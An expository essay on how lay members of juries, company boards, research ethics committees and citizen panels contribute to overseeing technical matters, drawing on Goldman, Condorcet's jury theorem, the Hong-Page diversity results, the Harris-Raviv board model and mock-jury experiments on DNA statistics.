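# What lay members contribute to the oversight of highly technical systems

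## Who lay overseers are and what they are asked to judge

Lay oversight means giving people without specialist training a say over technical matters, and often the final say. Juries decide whether a chemical caused a cancer. Company boards approve products that few of their directors could build. Research ethics committees, which must approve research on people before it starts, include members who have never worked in medicine. Some governments put technical questions to panels of ordinary citizens.

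That year Learned Hand, an American lawyer who later became a famous federal judge, published an article on expert witnesses. Courts call experts because jurors lack the experts' knowledge, but when two experts disagree, the same jurors must choose between statements that rest on what Hand called "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own" (quoted in Hans, 2025, *Juries Judging Science*).

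Hand's own remedy was for a neutral expert or board of experts, called by neither side, to advise the jury on the general science. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, thinks neutral experts would almost surely explain things better than partisan ones, but doubts that they solve the problem, since a juror still needs some non-arbitrary way to decide whom to believe. Dillon concludes that only people with expertise in a field can make a warranted judgment on a scientific fact within it, so courts should take on scientists as officers. But much of what overseers decide is not a question of scientific fact, so this argument does not cover it.

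### What "lay" means

A lay member is a member of an overseeing body who lacks domain expertise, meaning trained and practised knowledge of the particular system or science under oversight. Lay members may be experts in other fields. Ben Bernanke, for example, chaired the US Federal Reserve for eight years, shared a Nobel prize in economics, and would be among the leading experts on a question about bank runs. But as a trustee who helps oversee an AI company, he is a lay member.

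Under British law, *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* defines a lay member of an ethics committee as someone with no formal qualification related to clinical research or healthcare and no professional experience in either. The Health Research Authority, the public body that appoints the committees in England, gives examples that include lawyers, chaplains, people with science degrees, statisticians who have never worked on healthcare research, and veterinary surgeons. A vet knows more pharmacology than a chaplain, so lay status comes in degrees, although the law treats it as a yes-or-no matter. The examples also include healthcare assistants, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that excludes professional experience in healthcare.

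Lay status is different from independence, which means having no ties to the organisation, though people often confuse the two. An independent director has no job at, or material tie to, the company but may still be an expert, such as a retired chip engineer on a chipmaker's board. A person can also be lay without being independent, as the Health Research Authority counts managers in pharmaceutical companies as lay so long as they take no part in delivering research. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) treats the two separately. It requires every institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics committee, to have at least one member whose main concerns are nonscientific and at least one with no affiliation to the institution, whether personal or through immediate family. A university's own historian could meet only the first requirement, and a cardiologist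 from an unaffiliated hospital only the second. The University of Wolverhampton's *Lay Membership of Ethics Committees* blurs the distinction by including the absence of any vested interest in its description of a lay member.

Representing a community is a different task. International guidelines quoted in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) call for community members or patients' representatives who can speak for the values of the people in a study. Someone who has lived with kidney disease for twenty years and a lawyer with no connection to the disease may both count as lay, but only the first can do this for a kidney trial. The Wolverhampton guidance states that no individual lay member can represent the whole of public opinion.

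Lay people can be clever and well educated, but they lack training in the subject they are judging. Hans cites a finding that only 7.35% of US federal judges took a science or technology degree, so on most scientific evidence the judge is a lay person too. Outsiders need time and effort to learn what insiders already know, though clever ones learn faster.

### The four bodies

Courts summon jurors more or less at random, usually from electoral rolls and similar lists, and judges and lawyers then remove some of them. In the American system, six to twelve jurors decide whether a defendant is guilty or liable and, in many civil cases, how much the loser pays. Experts testify to the jury, mostly paid by one side, and take no part in its deliberations.

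Shareholders elect the directors of a company, usually from a list that the existing board has drawn up. The main US stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. They also require some financial literacy on the committee that oversees the accounts, but no general rule requires anyone on the board to understand the company's technology. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves strategy and large commitments. It hears from experts among the executives who sit on it as directors, and from other staff and consultants who come in to present. The outside directors learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they oversee.

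Research ethics committees include both lay people and specialists as members. England has 64 of these committees, with about 900 unpaid members in total, according to the Health Research Authority's *Managing REC members recruitment and appointment policy* (2026). Applicants complete an assessment and talk informally with a member of staff, who checks, among other things, that they can carry out a simple ethics review. A committee can approve a study, approve it with conditions or turn it down. It can also consult outside specialists, but they only advise. The US rule for drug trials, reproduced in FindLaw's *IRB membership*, also bars invited specialists from voting.

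A citizen panel is a group of ordinary citizens, often chosen by lot, who deliberate and report on a question. Organisers commonly adjust the draw so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex and education. Panels range from a dozen people to well over a hundred and meet for a few days to several months. Experts brief the members and answer questions, then leave them to write their recommendations. Governments are usually free to ignore the recommendations.

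Of the four, ethics committees have the most explicit rules on lay membership, and Britain has just rewritten its own. Until April 2026 the committees classed members as "expert", "lay" or "lay plus". At least a third of a committee reviewing drug trials had to be lay, and at least half of those had to be people who had never been health professionals, clinical researchers or directors of health bodies. In 2023 the Health Research Authority consulted on using the labels "expert" and "public" instead, but it did not adopt them. Since 28 April 2026 the designations have been lay, healthcare and social care, with a remainder category for people such as research managers and epidemiologists. A retired nurse, who could count as lay under the old rules, now belongs under healthcare.

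The required numbers also changed. According to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committees that review clinical trials*, a full meeting on a drug trial used to need seven members and now needs five, including the chair and at least one lay member. The law used to require a third of the committee to be lay members and now requires only one at the meeting. Lay membership was still close to the old minimum when the rules took effect. That week the authority's chief executive, Westmore (2026), reported in *People like you review health and social care research studies* that more than 280 of just over 900 members were lay, or about three in ten, and that they held around a third of chair and vice-chair posts. It is unclear whether those proportions will hold now that the law no longer sets a minimum share.

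Committee members needed clearer labels. Tumilty and colleagues report a British study in which some members could not say for certain whether they were "expert" or "lay". Definitions are also inconsistent in the US, where two federal regulators use almost identical wording to require a non-scientist on each board but give different guidance on who counts as one, according to the US health department's (HHS) *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist*.

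### Five kinds of judgment

Before a company tests a new heart-failure drug on 400 patients, somebody has to make at least five different judgments.

- A *technical-validity judgment* is a judgment on whether a test, study or calculation supports what someone claims from it. Are 400 patients, followed for six months, enough to show that the drug keeps people out of hospital?
- A *credibility judgment* concerns which of several experts to believe, and how far. One liver specialist thinks the abnormal blood tests in an earlier study were a warning sign, and another thinks they were noise.
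- A *process judgment* is about whether people free of conflicts of interest followed the agreed steps and left nothing material out. Does the lead investigator own shares in the company, and did the company hand over the earlier study that went badly?
- An *acceptability judgment* settles whether a risk of a given size is worth taking, and for whom. If one patient in 500 may suffer serious liver damage, is that a fair thing to ask of people who may gain nothing themselves?
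- A *disclosure judgment* is a judgment on whether those affected have been told what they need in terms they can understand. Would a tired 75-year-old reading the information sheet come away knowing about the liver risk?

Dillon's argument applies most strongly to the first of these. Saks (2023) calls falling back on the second, judging credibility, "more of an illusion than a solution". Jurors assess strangers all the time and may feel that they can tell an honest expert from a hired one, but to know which expert gave the fuller and more candid account, they would have to know what the other one left out.

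British ethics committees deal with the problem largely by leaving the technical part to others. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), they need not reconsider the quality of a study's science, which is the sponsor's responsibility and which relevant experts should already have reviewed. The medicines regulator is mainly responsible in law for safety in the trials it regulates. The committee still weighs risk against benefit and scrutinises consent, tasks close to the questions that Westmore thinks ordinary people are especially well placed to ask. It has limited oversight of process. Members declare their own conflicts of interest, but the committee does not investigate whether the applicant's information is true, so it would probably not find out if the company in the example had hidden its bad study.

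This division of labour is not strict. The 2025 regulations still require a committee's members, between them, to be able to evaluate the science and medical aspects of a drug trial as well as its ethics. Tumilty and colleagues give a reason for wanting this: a study too weak to produce useful knowledge cannot justify any risk to the people in it. Lay members who judge whether a trial is acceptable therefore rely on someone's judgment of whether it is technically valid.

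Jurors can sometimes reach sensible verdicts without fully understanding the technical evidence. Hans recounts a trade-secrets trial, first described by the legal scholar Richard Lempert, in which complex chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors. Lempert still thought all but one of their preferred verdicts were sensible, because a fair result did not depend on understanding the chemistry as a chemist would.

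### Why performance is hard to measure

Lempert could say only that the verdicts seemed sensible, and researchers can usually say no more. Juries in the American lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup have heard rival scientists dispute whether it causes a type of lymphoma. Some juries found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer, and one trial judge said there was credible evidence on both sides. No one can establish which verdicts were right. Acceptability judgments are even harder to check, because two careful committees could agree on every fact about the heart drug and still disagree about whether one in 500 is too many.

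One thing researchers measure instead is comprehension. They quiz people on the evidence, often after a mock jury, in which participants hear a simulated trial so that researchers can vary the evidence and measure the effect. These quizzes have right answers. For example, an experimenter can plant a flaw in a study and see who notices it. But a juror may understand all the testimony and still weigh it badly, and mock jurors know that their verdict won't affect a real defendant.

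Another yardstick is agreement with experts. In several large projects, researchers asked judges to write down the verdict they would have given in cases that a jury was deciding. Hans defends this comparison because a judge would decide the case if there were no jury. Her argument is a fair one about whether to keep juries, but it is weaker on whether juries get the science right, because judges use many of the same mental shortcuts, and two lay deciders can agree and both be mistaken.

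The remaining substitute is to look at later outcomes, such as profits, patient deaths and accidents, and studies of boards rely on it heavily. But outcomes have many causes, and boards do not acquire their members at random. A company already in trouble may recruit experts, who will then appear in the statistics alongside poor results they did not cause. For ethics committees, outcomes are also one-sided evidence, because they can reveal the harm done in an approved trial but not the good that a rejected trial might have done. Of the 38 studies that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed, 19 were surveys and 13 were interview studies, and the review found little evidence on what mix of members makes a committee most effective.

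## Theory: when non-experts improve a technical decision

A lay member might improve a technical decision by backing the right expert, adding a vote to a majority, trying an approach the specialists would not, or having no stake in the answer. Philosophers, mathematicians and economists have theories about all four, but each holds only under conditions that real overseers may not meet.

### Choosing which expert to believe

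In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether novices can have good reason to trust one expert over another while remaining novices, a puzzle that also bothered Learned Hand. He thinks they sometimes can, and discusses five kinds of evidence they might use.

The experts' own arguments are the most obvious evidence and the hardest to use. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only specialists can tell whether they are true. A novice usually can't tell how well they support the conclusion either, but can still watch the exchange. If one toxicologist answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. But a well-coached witness also sounds quick and fluent. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in adversarial courts.

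A novice can also count how many other experts agree. Suppose that a specialist calls a drug toxic 80% of the time when it is toxic and 20% of the time when it isn't. A novice who starts at even odds should put the probability that the drug is toxic at 80% after hearing this specialist call it toxic. If a second, equally reliable specialist has tested the drug separately and agrees, the probability rises to 94%. If the second specialist just repeats the first, it stays at 80%, however many others do the same. Goldman proves that a second expert's agreement should raise a novice's confidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Novices often can't tell whether this condition holds, because people in the same field tend to learn from the same few sources.

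Goldman treats degrees and professional accreditation as another form of agreement, since the bodies that award them certify that a person has mastered the methods and facts those bodies accept. Credentials are therefore weak evidence of expertise if a whole field is unsound. His example is the mental health professions, where he accepts the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that credentials are plentiful but real expertise is doubtful.

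Conflicts of interest are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a 1999 review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows who funded a study can discount its conclusions accordingly. This helps only if one expert is less compromised than the other. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, suggests that often every expert may have interests of their own, or nobody knows which ones do.

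Goldman puts most faith in track records. In 2001, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check. Repeated successes like this show that somebody has expertise, even to people who don't understand how it works, and proven experts can then vouch for others. Jurors, however, cannot look up a witness's record. And some experts never build a record that anyone could check, such as an engineer who estimates that a reactor will fail once in ten thousand years.

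So some bodies can judge credibility more easily than others. Jurors must rely on what the lawyers present, whereas a board or an ethics committee can ask who paid for a study, or what the same team forecast last time, before deciding whom to believe.

### Learning to talk to experts

Goldman's question was about people who stay novices. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe a level between novices and those who do the work, which they call interactional expertise. It is the ability to discuss the work with the people who do it, and it is acquired by spending a long time in their company. Those who can do the work itself, such as building a gravitational-wave detector, have contributory expertise. Everyone else judges experts from outside, using general knowledge about people to assess, for example, whether a speaker is dodging questions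 or has something to gain.

Collins, who had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, tested the idea by having one of them answer the same technical questions he did. Nine other physicists from the field compared the two sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

This suggests that lay members can become better at oversight with experience. A director who spends years talking to a company's engineers may learn to notice when an answer avoids the question, though still unable to rerun the test. This takes a great deal of time and may make the director somewhat less independent, because the director will have got to know and like the people being overseen.

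Collins and Evans also warn against judging expertise by formal qualifications. After the Chernobyl accident, officials advising sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, took little notice of what the farmers knew about how their flocks grazed, which affected how much radioactive caesium the sheep would take in. A committee that sorted its members by formal qualifications would probably class such a farmer as a lay member, despite the farmer's expertise on the question it was considering.

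### Counting votes

Even if no member can pick out the right expert, a majority may still get the answer right. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. It applies when a question has two possible answers, each voter is right more than half the time, and the voters err independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

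For nine members who are each right 60% of the time, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes:

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), for k = 5 to 9, which comes to about 0.73.

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 9 members are right. The same sum gives the figures for the other panels in this table.

| Who decides | Chance of a correct decision |
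|---|---|
| Nine independent members, each right 60% of the time | 73% |
| Nine independent members, each right 45% of the time | 38% |
| Nine members who all follow one briefing that is right 60% of the time | 60% |
| Seventeen independent members, each right 60% of the time | 80% |
| One expert, right 80% of the time | 80% |
| Three independent experts, each right 80% of the time | 90% |

One good expert beats the nine-member panel, and it takes seventeen such members to match the expert. The 45% row is worse than a coin toss but plausible, because people fall below half whenever a misconception they share pushes them towards the wrong answer, and technical questions have many common misconceptions.

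Independence is the harder condition to meet. If nine outside directors all read the same management briefing, their vote may be little more reliable than the briefing itself. Discussion also makes members' errors more alike, but it can still improve the decision. When nine people vote separately and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time. A group that talks until it agrees, and is then right 75% of the time, does slightly better.

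The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer. When a committee asks whether one serious liver injury in 500 patients is too many, the question may not have one. A vote on a question like this shows what the members are willing to accept, and its value depends on whether they resemble the people who will bear the risk.

### Searching in different ways

Condorcet's voters only choose between answers they are given, but overseers sometimes have to find a better one. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a team picked at random can do this better than a team of the best individual performers. By diversity they meant different ways of tackling a problem. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was among those who took the result further, reading it as showing that diverse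 groups of non-experts do better than experts on many problems.

The claim rests mainly on a computer simulation that Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*. They arranged 2,000 points in a loop, gave each a random score from 1 to 100, and set simulated searchers to look for high scores. Each searcher had three numbers between 1 and 12, checked the points that many steps ahead, and moved whenever it found a higher score. When one searcher in a team got stuck, the next took over from the same point. Teams of nine random searchers reached an average score of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for teams of the nine best individual searchers, and did better in 97.6% of runs. The best searchers had nearly the same numbers, so they got stuck in the same places.

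Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which Romaniega (2023) illustrates with a small example in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. Suppose a problem has four possible answers, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ann can turn a 25 into a 50 and a 75 into a 100, but she can't improve a 50. Bob can only turn a 50 into a 75, and Cat can only turn a 25 into a 50. Ann is the best on average, but two copies of Ann would get stuck at 50, just as one would. Ann and Bob together always reach 100. Ann and Cat can still get stuck at 50, so adding a different person helps only if that person can improve an answer where the others are stuck.

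The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions and the groups it compares. The assumptions guarantee that no individual always finds the best answer and that the whole pool working together always does. The theorem compares a random group, large enough to contain everybody in the pool, with a group made up of copies of the single best performer. In Thompson's illustration, fifty random picks from six problem solvers will almost certainly include all six, while the fifty best out of ten thousand random picks will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same one, a group no employer could hire. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, because it needs a further condition that no two answers have the same value.

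The theorem therefore fails as an argument for lay panels, but the simulation doesn't depend on it. Thompson thinks the random teams in the simulation won because randomness often helps a search, and found that teams picked for maximum diversity did worse than typical random teams. Grim and colleagues found the reverse, possibly because they measured diversity differently. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, under which two searchers with the same numbers in a different order can count as completely different. Grim and colleagues built teams whose members shared as few numbers as possible.

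A more serious problem is that the simulation may not contain any experts. When Grim and colleagues moved the searchers from one random loop to another, scores on the first barely predicted scores on the second (the correlation was 0.16), so the "best" searchers were mostly lucky. They then smoothed the loop so that neighbouring points had similar scores, and the correlation rose above 0.95. Once the loop was smooth enough, teams of the best searchers narrowly beat random teams, but random teams pulled ahead again when the searchers' numbers came from a wider range. In another version, all members searched at once and then restarted from the best point anyone had found. Mixed teams beat both all-expert and all-random teams in this version, and teams with three or four top performers out of nine did best.

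It is doubtful how far any of this applies to people. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) also replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), earlier research suggests that ability tends to matter more on hard technical or mathematical problems, and diversity more when a group is estimating a quantity.

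In the models, every member also recognises a better answer on sight and never makes an answer worse. Lay overseers may lack this skill. A director who can't tell a sound safety test from an unsound one does not meet the condition. A statistician on a board of chemists is a lay member in chemistry, but probably meets it when the question is about sample size.

### Bias against information on a board

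Hong and Page's searchers all want the same thing, but company managers may want a bigger project than is good for the owners. That is a large part of the reason companies have outside directors. *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) models when outside directors help and when they hinder.

The board has to choose the size of a project, s. The best size is a + p, where *a* is something that only the insiders know, such as how much the factory can produce, and *p* is something that the outsiders can find out with effort, such as where the market is heading. Profit falls with the square of the distance from the best size:

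profit = maximum profit − (s − (a + p))²

Outsiders want the best size, and insiders want a project that is bigger by an amount *b*.

Leaving *p* aside for now, suppose that *a* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 and that *b* is 2. If the outsiders let the insiders decide, the project is always 2 too big, and the outsiders lose 4. If the outsiders decide without knowing *a*, their best guess is 6, and they lose 12 on average. They would like the insiders to tell them *a*.

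The insiders have a reason to exaggerate *a*. If the outsiders believed whatever they heard, an insider who knew that *a* was 5 would say 7 to get the bigger project. The outsiders know this, so they don't believe an exact figure, and only a vague report is credible. With these numbers, insiders can credibly say only whether *a* is above or below 2, and the outsiders then choose 7 or 1. An insider who knows that *a* is exactly 2 wants a size of 4, which is equally far from 1 and 7. Insiders prefer 7 if *a* is higher than 2 and 1 if it is lower, so none of them gains by lying. The vague report cuts the outsiders' average loss from 12 to 7, but that is still more than the 4 they would lose by handing over the decision.

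Now let *b* be 4. The insiders can no longer credibly say anything. Handing over the decision would give an expected loss of 16, while deciding blind gives 12, so the outsiders should decide for themselves. In general, outsiders with no information of their own should keep the decision only if *b* is at least as large as the standard deviation of *a*, which here is about 3.5. Uninformed overseers therefore help when the loss from the insiders' bias is greater than the loss from deciding without the insiders' knowledge.

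An experiment by Gillette and colleagues, which Harris and Raviv describe, fits this rule. Insiders wanted the board to approve every project, although the average project lost money. The outsiders knew nothing about the projects but could veto them. In the vast majority of cases, the board approved only the profitable projects. Presumably the insiders saw that pushing bad projects would lead the outsiders to veto everything.

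Outsiders in the full model can also contribute knowledge. Harris and Raviv give the example of a finance professor who understands investment in general but must work to apply it to a particular company. Information cost in the model is the effort of applying that knowledge, rather than the usual time and effort of learning what insiders already know. If it is high enough, the outsiders don't bother. When they hand over a decision, outsiders also withhold some of what they know about *p*, because the insiders would add their extra 2 to whatever they heard.

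Whether insiders or outsiders should control the board depends on how these costs compare. Harris and Raviv find that owners do better with outsiders in control when the two sides' knowledge matters about equally, and with insiders in control when the insiders' knowledge matters far more. Insider control can also make outside directors work harder, because insiders delegate decisions only to outsiders who have informed themselves.

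Adding outsiders gives each director more reason to leave the studying to others, because one informed director can tell the rest. If five directors each have a 30% chance of mastering an issue, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will. If the board doubled to ten and each director worked half as hard, cutting each one's chance to 15%, the chance that at least one would master it would drop to 80%.

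Harris and Raviv apply the same reasoning to the committees that oversee a company's accounts. The outsiders on these committees have no information about earnings that the managers lack, so unless the managers are badly biased, the outsiders will accept their figures and it makes no difference who controls the committee. This conclusion depends on the strong assumption that outsiders cannot check what insiders tell them. In practice, committees hire auditors, and boards can dismiss a chief executive for lying. Process judgments rely on these powers, so the model probably understates what outsiders without technical knowledge can do.

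### Predictions

These arguments lead to several predictions that researchers could test.

- Lay people should judge experts better when they can see funding and track records than when they hear only the arguments, and a polished delivery should mislead them. An experimenter could give this information to some mock juries and withhold it from others.
- A lay panel that hears from several independent experts should do better than one that gets a single briefing. On questions where most people share a misconception, large panels that decide by majority vote should do worse than small ones.
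- Overseers who have spent years around a field should notice more evasive answers than equally clever newcomers.
- Mixed groups should beat all-expert groups on open-ended problems, but only if the lay members put forward ideas of their own. If they mostly defer, the group has gained nothing except extra chairs.
- Managers should tell outside directors less as the two sides' interests move apart.
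- Where a new rule forces companies to add outside directors, the companies that are cheap for an outsider to understand should gain and the ones that are costly to understand should lose. Researchers have tested this on company boards. Simply comparing boards as they stand would not settle it, because companies do not add outsiders at random.

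## Experiments with mock jurors

Most experiments with mock juries test how well lay people judge technical validity, which should be their weakest area. They learn a fair amount of science in an hour or two, but they often miss flaws in research and draw the wrong conclusions from statistics.

### The Delaware DNA experiment

In *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) studied 480 people who had reported for jury duty at a courthouse in Wilmington, Delaware, in late 2003 but were not needed. They volunteered to watch a 70-minute video of a mock trial for $50, then deliberated in sixty juries of eight until they agreed or gave up. They answered questions about the science before and after deliberating.

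The mock trial, adapted from a real Connecticut case, concerned a bank robbery by a masked man. Police found the robber's sweatshirt with two hairs in the hood, and a laboratory compared their mitochondrial DNA with that of the defendant's hair. Laboratories use mitochondrial DNA when they have too little material for an ordinary DNA test. It passes only from mother to child, so everyone in the same maternal line shares the same type. Some unrelated people share it too, so a match narrows the set of possible sources but doesn't identify one person.

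The defendant's hair matched, and an FBI expert testified that only one white man in 5,072 had this type of mitochondrial DNA, which left about six possible sources among the 29,000 white men in the area. The defence expert put the number at about 57. The FBI does not rule a suspect out over a single difference, because one person's cells can carry slightly different versions of mitochondrial DNA (heteroplasmy). The defence expert argued that men who were one difference away should therefore also count as possible sources.

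Ten juries had no aids, and ten could only take notes. The other forty could also take notes. Of these, ten could send written questions to DNA experts, ten had a checklist, ten had a notebook, and ten had all of these aids. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) reproduces the checklist, which had seven steps for working through the DNA evidence, from whether the robber had worn the sweatshirt to how likely the hairs were to be the defendant's. The notebook held the checklist, the experts' slides, a glossary and a list of witnesses.

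Dann and colleagues scored each juror on eight true-or-false and similar questions about the DNA evidence. These are the average scores:

| Aids | Before deliberating (out of 8) | After deliberating (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |
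| Everyone | 5.63 | 5.83 |

Most jurors learned the basics. Before deliberating, 89% knew that ordinary DNA is better than mitochondrial DNA at proving identity, and 84% knew that mitochondrial DNA does not come from both parents. The researchers also had the defendant mention a half-brother in the area, with the same father but a different mother, whom no lawyer or expert discussed further. After deliberating, 90% of jurors correctly answered that such a half-brother could not be the source of the DNA. To answer correctly, they had to apply the science to a new fact, which is more impressive than remembering it.

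Jurors found heteroplasmy harder. The prosecutor claimed that it was irrelevant because the defendant did not show it. This was wrong because the question was how many other men the test would fail to rule out. About two-thirds of jurors rejected the claim on the questionnaire, but in the recorded deliberations several jurors repeated it to one another as a reason to dismiss the defence expert (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007, *Science in the Jury Box*). Some jurors who can pick the right answer on a questionnaire probably don't use it when they argue about the verdict.

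The aids made little difference to jurors' comprehension. None of the five groups with aids scored significantly higher than the group with none. After deliberation, the checklist, notebook and all-aids groups did score higher than the group that could only take notes, but that group had the lowest score of the six. Jurors with every aid scored about a third of a question higher than jurors with none. Dann and colleagues ran four kinds of comparison, with differing results, and concluded that the effect on comprehension may be modest.

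Jurors liked the aids much more than the jurors' scores justified. Most of those who had the checklist called it helpful, yet only two of the twenty juries that had it tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway. Only 22% of the jurors who could ask questions did so, and they had taken more science and mathematics courses than those who did not. Their questions were often good. Of the 49 they put to the experts, ten were about the FBI's database, a weak point in the prosecution's case because it was not a random sample and did not come from the town.

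Education made more difference than any aid. Scores rose with each level of schooling, and jurors who had taken more science and mathematics courses did better still. Jurors with scientific jobs also scored higher, but this difference disappeared once the researchers took their courses into account. People with reservations about science scored lower, while optimism about science made no difference. Nearly all the jurors were new to mitochondrial DNA, so the advantage came from general scientific education rather than expertise in the subject. A lay member with a science degree in another field may therefore be much more useful on technical questions than one without a science degree. Hans and colleagues consider whether courts should pick graduates for complex cases, and point out that this would make juries less representative, even if it made them more accurate.

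The juries might still have disagreed even if their members had understood more. After watching the same video, 20 juries convicted, 26 acquitted and 14 could not reach a verdict. The researchers had deliberately made the rest of the evidence ambiguous, so careful jurors could reasonably differ.

### Two mistakes with probabilities

DNA evidence invites two well-known errors, and the numbers in the Delaware trial illustrate both.

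The *prosecutor's fallacy* confuses the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. By the defence expert's figures, an innocent white man had a 0.2% chance of matching. A juror who commits the fallacy concludes that the defendant has only a 0.2% chance of being innocent. But about 57 men in the area would match. If the hairs came from one of them and no other evidence pointed to any one of them, there would be a 56 in 57 chance, or about 98%, that the hairs came from someone other than the defendant.

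The match cuts the number of possible sources from 29,000 to 57, which makes the defendant about 500 times as likely to be the source as before. The *defence attorney's fallacy* is to conclude that the match is worthless because 57 men match. Other evidence can narrow the 57 further. One juror made this point by telling the others that the area did not have 57 six-foot men with a scar on the face.

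It is hard to say how many jurors made the first mistake. After the trial, 48% agreed that the DNA evidence showed about a 1% chance that someone else had committed the crime. Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, think this figure overstates the problem, because a juror could reach 1% by valid reasoning. For example, a juror who thought the other evidence made guilt as likely as not, and put the chance of a coincidental match at 1%, should conclude that the chance of innocence is roughly 1%.

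To get a better estimate, the researchers looked at jurors who accepted that the test ruled out at least 99% of people. Of these, 55% agreed with the 1% statement, compared with 39% of the jurors who rejected the 99% figure and so had no such figure to reverse. The 16-point difference is a rough estimate of how many committed the fallacy. It assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike, which the researchers admit is a big assumption.

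More jurors seemed to make the second mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy, with 40% agreeing that the DNA evidence was completely irrelevant because other people could be the source. The defence lawyer in the video openly argued this, whereas the researchers had the prosecutor avoid the opposite fallacy. Some of the 40% may have believed the lawyer, so the result does not show that the defence attorney's fallacy comes more naturally to people.

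After deliberation, the share of jurors who correctly rejected the 1% statement fell from 43% to 32%, and the share who rejected the claim of irrelevance stayed at 51%. Scores on several of the factual questions went up, though. A jury can correct a slip of memory if one member remembers the testimony, but when half the jury shares a misconception, discussion may well spread it. The same risk follows from the theory behind Condorcet's jury theorem. Jurors may also have found a 1% chance of innocence easier to accept because they had become surer of the defendant's guilt, with their average estimate rising from 69% to 75%.

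The evidence mostly contradicts many lawyers' fear that statistics will dazzle juries. In the earlier experiments that Kaye and colleagues reviewed, people usually gave a DNA match less weight than they mathematically should have. If the other evidence puts the odds that the defendant is the source at two to one, and 2% of innocent people would match, the odds after a match should be 100 to one, but most people give lower odds. Some have good reason to, because they suspect that the laboratory made a mistake, and the calculation assumes that it did not.

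### Spotting a flawed study

In the Delaware experiment, two experts supplied much of the criticism for the jurors. Other experiments test whether lay people notice three common flaws when nobody points them out. An expert might testify that suggestive questions make children misremember events, and cite a study in which researchers questioned a hundred children.

- The study has a *missing control group* if every child got suggestive questions. Without a group that got neutral questions, nobody can tell how many mistakes the children would have made anyway.
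- It has a *confound* if the groups differed in some other way that could explain the result. Perhaps the children who got suggestive questions were also younger.
- It allows *experimenter bias* if the interviewers knew which result the researchers hoped for and could have nudged the children towards it.

In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) gave 223 people who were eligible for jury service a written account of a child sexual abuse case in which a defence expert described a study of witness memory. Some participants read a sound version of the study, and others read a version with a single flaw (a missing control group, a confound or experimenter bias). Only the missing control group significantly lowered their ratings of the evidence. It may be easier to notice because it leaves an obvious gap in the description, whereas to notice a confound the reader must think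 of another explanation for the result.

Some participants also read that a journal had published the study. When the study had no control group, publication made them think the defendant was more likely to be guilty, even though the expert was testifying for the defence. This is hard to explain if people simply treat publication as a sign of quality.

The psychologist Kovera, who has studied the subject for thirty years, gives a gloomier summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. It covers several experiments, including one in which McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez tested 248 people on the same three flaws. It concludes that jurors failed to recognise any of the three, including missing control groups. On either account, lay people cannot be relied on to catch a confound or a biased experimenter on their own.

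Judges do not seem to be any better than jurors at recognizing weak evidence. Kovera and McAuliff asked judges whether they would let a psychologist testify about a study in a workplace harassment case, and varied the study in the same three ways. The study's quality had no effect on their decisions. In a later experiment by Chorn and Kovera, judges were about as willing to admit the results of an unreliable intelligence test as those of a reliable one. The judges' professional standing and long experience of weighing evidence were not enough to make them screen out the weaker evidence. The comparison with jurors is loose, because the jurors rated a study's quality while the judges decided whether to admit it. A judge may let in weak evidence in the hope that the other side will expose it.

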